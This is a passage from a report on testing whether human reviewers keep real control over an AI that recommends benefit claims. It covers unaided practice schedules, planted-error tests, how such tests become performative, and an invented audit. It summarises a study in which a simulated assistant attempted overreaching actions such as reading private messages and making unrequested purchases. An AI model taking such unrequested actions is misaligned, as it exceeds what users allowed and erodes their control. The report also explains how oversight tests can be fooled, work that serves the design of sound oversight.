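| Activity | Who | How often | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide one live claim before seeing the recommendation | All 40 reviewers | Every working day | Custom. The simulator study supports short manual periods but followed people for only about 40 minutes afterwards |
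| Decide 40 past claims without the AI | 15 outage reviewers | Every three months | Some evidence. Pilots' thinking skills had faded after four months without flying |
| Decide 40 past claims without the AI | The other 25 reviewers | Once a year | Custom, chosen for its cost |
| Respond to planted errors | All 40 reviewers | 20 a month | Airport custom for the rate, and a calculation for how long to collect scores |
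| Work through an outage drill without notice | Outage reviewers and duty managers | Once a year | Custom |

Each day, the system picks one non-urgent claim at random and hides the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has entered a decision and explained it in one sentence. She then sees the recommendation and records which of the two is better founded. If she and the AI still disagree, a second reviewer settles the claim before the letter goes out. This procedure uses the steps from *Borrowed or kept?* and protects the claimant.

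Each of these claims takes about 14 minutes longer than usual, which adds up to 192 hours a month for the whole office. Second reviewers would have at most about 126 disagreements to settle, taking another 50 hours. The longer sessions average 113 hours a month. Altogether, the schedule takes about 5.5% of the reviewers' time, or the work of just over two people, not counting the time for planted errors.

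The daily claim gives each reviewer only 20 unaided claims a month, compared with the 400 she decided before the AI was introduced. Nobody knows whether a twentieth of the old practice is enough to preserve her ability. The quarterly sessions test this. So that reviewers also learn from the sessions, each should afterwards see the right answers and the documents that show why they are right. About four of the 40 claims should be of a kind she hasn't met in earlier sessions.

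Few people should be exempt from the unaided practice. The quality team can skip it because it already rechecks about 1,000 claims a month without the AI, and so can new reviewers who don't have the AI yet. A real outage can replace the next session for everyone who worked through it, if it lasts a week and the quality team scores a sample of the decisions.

High scorers shouldn't be exempt. A score from 40 claims is too uncertain to justify a year off, and the pilots who struggled to navigate were very experienced. Team leaders also need at least the yearly session, because they decide which overrides stand.

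### What triggers an extra session

A new version of the AI changes which mistakes a reviewer has to catch but not what she can do alone, so the office should change the planted errors before it considers another unaided session. It can run the new version on past claims, collect its mistakes and use them as that month's planted errors. It should also repeat the test of advice influence on "good reason" claims, because a more persuasive explanation could change those decisions even if the AI is no more accurate. If the new version takes over a step that reviewers used to do, such as averaging irregular pay, the office should hold an unaided session before the switch to get a baseline.

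New staff start without the AI and get access once they score at least 85% on 40 claims, which guards against never-skilling and provides a baseline. As a precaution, they take another session early, after three months, though there is no good evidence that newly learned claims skills fade faster than old ones.

Anyone who has been away for three months or more takes a session before returning to the outage list. This rule follows the FAA's advice on absences, and the three-month threshold comes from the same pilot experiment as the quarterly interval.

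The office should act on a falling score only when the drop is larger than chance usually produces. The 25 reviewers who aren't on the outage list have no pass mark for unaided work, so the office can call them back when they get at least seven fewer claims right out of 40 than the year before. If everyone's true accuracy stayed at 88%, chance alone would cause a drop that large for about one of the 25 every three years. For planted errors, the existing rule for following up a very low monthly score is enough.

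Slow declines are harder to see in individual sessions. An outage reviewer's four sessions in a year total 160 claims, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the office should also look at the yearly average.

### After a poor result

An outage reviewer who scores below 85% takes a second set of 40 claims within two weeks, and she loses her place on the list only if she fails both sets. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 88% would fail both about 4% of the time, compared with about 82% for one whose true accuracy had dropped to 75%. The list has a few more people than the office needs, so those who lose their place can practise without leaving it short-staffed.

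Practice should focus on the kinds of claims a reviewer gets wrong. If most of her wrong answers involve irregular pay, she could decide five such claims a day for two weeks, checking each answer with an experienced caseworker before starting the next. She would then take a third set. Meanwhile she keeps her normal work and pay, since only people on the outage list have to decide claims without the AI. If she still falls short, the office should replace her on the list and keep testing whether she catches errors.

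A reviewer who does well alone but misses planted errors already has the skill that more unaided practice would train, so she needs a different remedy. The office should first ask whether she noticed the errors but let them through to avoid the paperwork, which practice would not fix. If not, it can try giving her two unaided claims a day, spaced through the shift, and then measure her catch rate on 40 more planted errors.

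If many reviewers get worse at the same time, the office should change the schedule of unaided work before it retrains anyone. The 15 outage reviewers together decide 600 claims per session, so a 4-point fall in their average is about twice its standard error. After such a fall, the office could double everyone's daily unaided claims and see whether scores improve in the next session. It should also check whether harder test claims or new benefit rules explain the fall.

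### Testing the schedule itself

Since so many of the intervals are based on custom, the office should treat them as guesses and test the ones it can. It could introduce the daily unaided claim for 20 reviewers chosen at random and wait three months before giving it to the other 20. Each group would respond to 1,200 planted errors, enough to detect a difference of about 6 percentage points in the share they catch. The office should also compare wrong overrides, in case the daily claim only makes people more suspicious. If it finds no difference, there could still be a smaller benefit, but the office would have reason to ask whether the daily claim is worth 242 hours a month.

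The same trial would provide much weaker evidence about skill, because two groups of 20 are too small to reliably detect a modest change in unaided accuracy, and three months may be too short for any effect to appear. Several offices with the same AI could pool their reviewers and run the comparison for a year. They could also vary the interval, with some reviewers doing an unaided session every three months and others every six, which would produce the kind of evidence the FAA's working group couldn't find for pilots.

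## How tests become performative and how to detect it

A performative test is one that an office can run and pass without showing or improving anyone's real control. Few tests start out that way. The benefits office might begin with good planted errors and sessions in which reviewers really work without AI, and two years later still produce the same monthly report even though the scores no longer measure its reviewers' control well.

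One way to check a test is to work out how someone with no control would score on it. The table does this for three imaginary reviewers who each decide 1,000 real claims and 20 planted errors a month. The first accepts every recommendation, the second overrides 5 in every 100 at random, and the third recognises which claims are planted, overrides those and accepts the rest.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Overrides at random | Recognises planted claims |
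|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real claims | 95% | 90.5% | 95% |
| Override rate on real claims | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Planted errors caught | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Real errors caught, according to a recheck | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Any of them could also say in a staff survey that she feels in control. Only the recheck of real claims exposes all three. The recheck finds too few errors to score individual reviewers, so the office still needs its other tests, but it should keep comparing their results with the recheck's.

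### Reviewers recognise the test

If reviewers catch far more planted errors than real ones, they may be recognising the planted claims, or the planted errors may be easier to spot. (Odd-looking planted images made little difference at the airport.) The prepared claims with correct recommendations can help separate these explanations. Suppose reviewers open five of the six pages in those files but only two in ordinary ones. The prepared files contain no error to notice, so something else about the claims must be revealing that they were prepared.

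A sudden rise in the catch rate for one planted claim is another sign that people recognize it as a test. Sometimes technical details reveal which claims are planted, such as claim numbers that run in sequence or a batch that always arrives at nine in the morning.

The office can fix this by making new planted errors from the AI's recent mistakes, sending them through the same intake as real claims and retiring them early. It can't disguise an unaided session, but it can include ten new claims in each set of 40 and compare the whole team's scores on old and new claims. Much higher scores on the old claims suggest that reviewers remember the answers.

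### Overrides made to meet a quota

A regulator's advice can lead to an override quota. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes European and British guidance warning that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. Because the AI is wrong about 5% of the time, a manager who reads this guidance might require reviewers to override at least 5% of its recommendations.

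Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations in a month, 950 of them correct, and a reviewer has to override at least 50. By the last week she has corrected 20 wrong recommendations. If she then overrides 30 correct ones to meet the quota, she ends the month with 940 correct decisions, fewer than the 970 she would have had without the quota and the 950 the AI would have had alone.

When reviewers override the AI to meet a quota, their overrides bunch at the end of the month, their override rates all sit just above the minimum, and their written reasons mention no document. They may also choose to override small claims that nobody will argue about. The clearest evidence comes from rechecking overrides from the first and last weeks of the month separately. If 70% of the early ones are correct but only 20% of the late ones are, the office should drop the quota and go back to its pass marks for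 errors caught and wrong overrides.

### Reviewers lack the time or authority to act

A planted-error test that gives a reviewer a quiet room and 24 minutes per claim measures how well she catches errors under conditions her job doesn't allow. At work she has less than ten minutes per claim, so she may pass every test and still miss most errors in her normal queue.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the same mismatch with AI agents. Companies tell users to "audit", "review" and "double-check" the output, but give them almost none of the tools needed to do this well. Users must also supervise the agent while using it to do their own work. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that they, too, often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews the output, what evidence they use, and what authority they have to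 overrule it.

If reviewers miss errors because they lack time, the catch rate should fall as the queue grows. The office can test this by giving 20 randomly chosen reviewers a fifth fewer claims for one month and leaving the other 20 reviewers' workload unchanged. Each group's claims include 400 planted errors, enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points if the usual catch rate is 85%. If the lighter queue helps, the solution is fewer claims per reviewer or more staff, and retraining would waste time. During the experiment, someone else has to decide the 4,000 claims that the first group gives up.

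Reviewers who lack authority leave a different pattern in the records. They read the page that contradicts the recommendation but accept the recommendation anyway. If a third of all misses look like this, the office should ask those reviewers what stopped them and reconsider requiring the team leader's signature.

The office can also test the reviewer's authority directly. According to Jarmak, an effective gate connects the reviewer's decision to the point where the system carries out the action, and should be tested "as a failure experiment". At the benefits office, a tester could override the refusal of a dummy claim and check that the system doesn't print a refusal letter. The test takes an afternoon, and the office should repeat it after every change to the payment software.

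### Poor results change nothing

Averaging several scores can easily hide a bad result. Suppose the office gives itself 100 for completed training, 95 for its override rate, 90 for the staff survey and 41 for planted errors caught. The average is 81.5, which is above the pass mark of 80 even though reviewers miss most of the planted errors.

Hsu and colleagues avoid this in their proposed reliability profiles for AI agents in banks. Each profile has minimum guarantees, called "floors", and missing a safety floor blocks the profile even if average performance is high. Each profile also lists changes that invalidate it, such as a model update or new tools, and the bank has to test again after any of them.

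An auditor can check whether a test has become performative by asking for the last three poor results and what the office changed within 60 days of each. Warning signs include a pass mark lowered after the scores came in and the same finding in four reports in a row, with "further training" listed as the response each time.

A record with no poor results is also suspicious. If all 40 reviewers truly catch 85% of planted errors, about seven should fall below 80% in any month through bad luck. The chance that none do is well under 1 in 1,000. When nobody ever fails, the planted errors are probably too easy, or someone is removing failures from the report.

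The fix is to decide the consequences before the test. For example, the office might commit to sending every refusal to a second caseworker if the catch rate stays below 60% for two months. The commitment should name the manager who has to act, and that manager should have the power to switch the AI off for some claims.

### The test measures felt control

People can value control that barely changes the outcome. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 students on a mathematics test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

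In a laboratory study with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
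| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Even if someone adjusted every one of the model's predictions by 2 percentiles in the right direction, its average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5. People who were allowed to adjust the predictions by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.33 on average, but having the option made them much more willing to choose the model.

This helped the participants, because the model forecast better than they did, and those who could adjust its forecasts made smaller errors overall. But willingness to use a system is a poor measure of agency. If the benefits office let reviewers reword refusal letters but not change the decision, they might accept the AI more readily and feel more involved. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model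 was better than they were.

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which controls that had no effect on a system still made users feel more in control. People may also feel in control of their own action but not of its outcome. In the experiment by Didion and colleagues, participants immediately felt agency over the beep that followed their key press, but not over the final result. A survey question about "using the system" could easily mix up the two, so the office should ask separately whether people feel in control of pressing the button and of what the claimant receives.

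Approval ratings have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

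The researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, users who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation more favourably than average, but users who had acted against their own values or judgement gave much lower ratings. Users in the second group often expressed regret, for example after sending a message the AI had written and deciding that "it wasn't me".

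Users' ratings may reveal a loss of judgement that users notice, but they are little help in detecting one that users miss. The study can't show that users preferred the risky replies, because nobody knows how they would have rated other replies. People who choose to leave ratings may also be unlike other users.

A few studies have examined both how much control people feel and how much AI influences them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. It suggests that this feeling may have hidden how much the assistant influenced which ideas they wrote about. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), advice that used personal context moved people's rankings closer to the AI's but did not detectably change their ratings of the AI. People did report feeling more influenced, so a direct question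 about influence can detect an effect that a question about satisfaction misses.

The office can therefore keep its survey but ask about things it can check. Before seeing the real figure, reviewers could estimate what share of the planted errors they caught last month. If they guess 85% and the answer is 41%, the survey has shown that they overestimate how many errors they catch. The office could also ask how often they let an error through because of the paperwork, which no computer log records.

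### People who wrote their own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether people control an AI agent better when they set their own rules for it. The study analysed results from 113 people in the United States who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

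Yan compared three ways of giving permission. In one group, people approved or rejected every action. In another, an AI model let 8 of the required actions through and asked the person about the other 10 actions, including all 7 overreaching ones. People in the third group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

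| Result | Asked about every action | Model chose what to ask | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |
| Requests for permission per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people asked about everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap from the group with the AI model was 14.5 points (3.2 to 25.8), but was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the required actions stayed high in all three groups. Writing rules reduced the number of requests, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time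 spent writing them.

People in this group chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked both overreaching actions without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Yet people in all three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between the groups.

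The 66.8% excludes actions that people had already blocked by choosing "never", and others were perhaps more willing to approve the actions that remained. The share blocked overall is a fairer comparison because it includes those automatic blocks. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group alone after the original random assignment. But the result was similar among the people recruited before that, with a gap of 25.0 points between the rules group and the group asked about every action.

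Another problem is deciding what counts as a mistake. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which they hadn't requested but many people might welcome. Excluding that call, their approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%, and the rate for people with their own rules falls from 67% to 61%. The gap between the groups remains, but a planted error at the benefits office should be wrong by a standard the reviewer already accepts.

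The people asked about every action could tell overreaching actions from required ones fairly well. They rejected 60% of overreaching actions and about 6% of required ones (d′ of about 1.8, c of about 0.7). Their main weakness was a reluctance to refuse. This was a short simulation with no real money or messages, so people may be more careful with their own accounts, or less careful after months of requests.

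For an office that writes its own oversight rules, the useful figure is the share of those rules that settle a decision in advance. The rule "A reviewer considers every refusal" is an "ask" rule, because it leaves the decision to a hurried reviewer. The rule "No refusal goes out while a payslip is missing from the file" stops the refusal however busy the reviewer is. Yan suggests showing people examples of the decisions an "ask" rule will send back to them, and letting them turn decisions they make repeatedly into narrower rules.

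### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green objects to more than badly run tests. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasised the decision-maker's discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require.

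A government agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves every decision the algorithm makes. Giving people real discretion often doesn't help either, because they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Policies that ask for meaningful input usually require the person to understand the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Telling people not to rely too heavily on the algorithm doesn't remove automation bias.

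Green argues that these policies therefore do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to use and move the blame to the person at the end of the process. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators hadn't chosen to buy it.

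A benefits office could do the same to its reviewers by giving them ten minutes per claim, requiring a signature for every override, and then blaming them for wrong refusals that carry their names. A planted-error test could make this worse by giving managers a score to cite when they blame reviewers.

The best reply is to accept much of this and use tests to find out where it is true. An imperfect test can still predict real performance. Airport screeners who found more planted weapons also found more real items in covert tests, although their scores didn't give the exact detection rate. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Those workers could look up the original records, as claims reviewers can. His argument is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, where nobody can look up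 the answer when deciding.

Tests can also keep reviewers used to exercising their authority to overrule the AI. A reviewer who overrides a planted error every few days, and hears from her office that she was right, gets regular practice at saying no, while someone who overrides the AI once a year may wonder whether she is allowed to. This part of the reply is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

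The best answer to Green's worry about blame is that tests can expose bad working conditions. If the catch rate is 80% with a short queue and 45% with a long one, whoever sets the workload is probably responsible for the drop. Individual scores alone would hide this cause, so the office has to report results by queue length, team and type of claim, and let staff representatives see them.

Green wants agencies to test how people use an algorithm before adopting it, first in experiments with lay people and then with practitioners, and to keep monitoring its use afterwards. He would also require agencies to justify the algorithm in public and get democratic approval. Good test scores can't replace that approval. Using an algorithm that violates people's rights is wrong even if a reviewer catches every error, and the reviewer's high score could make the algorithm harder to challenge. Whoever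 receives the test results therefore needs the power to end the use of the AI as well as to retrain the reviewers.

### An audit of the benefits office

The figures in this example are invented. After two years of testing, the benefits office reports that its reviewers are firmly in control. They override 5% of recommendations, which matches the AI's error rate, and they catch 88% of planted errors. The director asks an outside auditor to confirm this, and the auditor collects new evidence for each figure.

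| Measure | The office's report | The auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 5 in 100 recommendations | 20% of overrides correct (40 of 200) |
| Planted errors caught | 88% | 41% with new errors (164 of 400) |
| Unaided accuracy of the outage reviewers | 89% | 76% on new claims (456 of 600) |
| Felt control | 92% say they have the final say | Reviewers guess that they catch 85% of errors |
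| Correct overrides that take effect | Not measured | 35% (14 of 40) |

The auditor starts with the overrides because they look healthy. She draws a random sample of 200 from one month and has two caseworkers decide each claim again. Of the 80 overrides from the first three weeks, 27 were correct, compared with 13 of the 120 from the last week. Reviewers explain that the office requires at least 4 overrides per 100 claims, and that they make up any shortfall at the end of the month by overriding small claims.

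The planted errors come from a library of 60 claims that nobody has updated since the tests began. The auditor creates new test claims from the AI's recent mistakes and gives ten to each reviewer. To check that the new claims aren't harder, she asks two caseworkers who have seen neither set to find the errors in both, and they do equally well on each. The reviewers also open far more pages in the office's prepared claims than in real ones, even when the recommendation is correct. Most of the 88% is therefore due to reviewers recognizing the test claims.

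The unaided sessions have the same fault, because the 15 outage reviewers had seen the same 40 claims every three months. On 40 new claims, at 24 minutes each, only three reviewers reach the pass mark of 85%, and the office needs ten to decide its urgent claims in an outage. The auditor can conclude that the office isn't ready for an outage, but she doesn't know how much of the fall from the old average of 88% is due to the AI, because some of the 15 joined later and the benefit rules have changed.

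Finally, she follows the 200 overrides through to payment. Of the 40 correct ones, team leaders reversed 21 and the payment system did not apply 5, so only 14 reached the claimant. Of the 160 incorrect ones, 120 took effect. Team leaders tell her that they sign small claims without reading them and look harder at large awards, where most of the correct overrides were.

The whole office makes about 2,000 overrides a month. If the sample is typical, reviewers correct 400 of the AI's 2,000 wrong recommendations, and about 140 of those corrections reach a claimant. Overrides also turn about 1,200 correct recommendations into wrong decisions. Claimants would therefore get roughly 1,060 more correct decisions a month if reviewers accepted every recommendation. The figure of 14 out of 40 is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, but overrides would do far more harm than good even if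 every correct one took effect.

The auditor doesn't recommend removing the reviewers, because the office's own rules caused much of the damage. She asks the director to abolish the quota that week, repair the payment system, and reopen the claims where someone blocked a correct override. From then on, overrides that name a document in the file take effect without a signature, and the quality team rechecks 200 of them each month. The office replaces both sets of test claims, and the outage reviewers practise on the kinds of claim they got wrong.

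A second caseworker also decides every urgent refusal from the file before the letter goes out, until reviewers catch at least 60% of new planted errors. If half of the 4,000 urgent claims are refusals, this takes 800 hours a month, the work of five full-time reviewers. The director can borrow staff from another office or let less urgent claims wait longer. The auditor returns in three months with another set of planted errors, and the director agrees in writing to stop using the AI for refusals if the catch rate is still below 60%.
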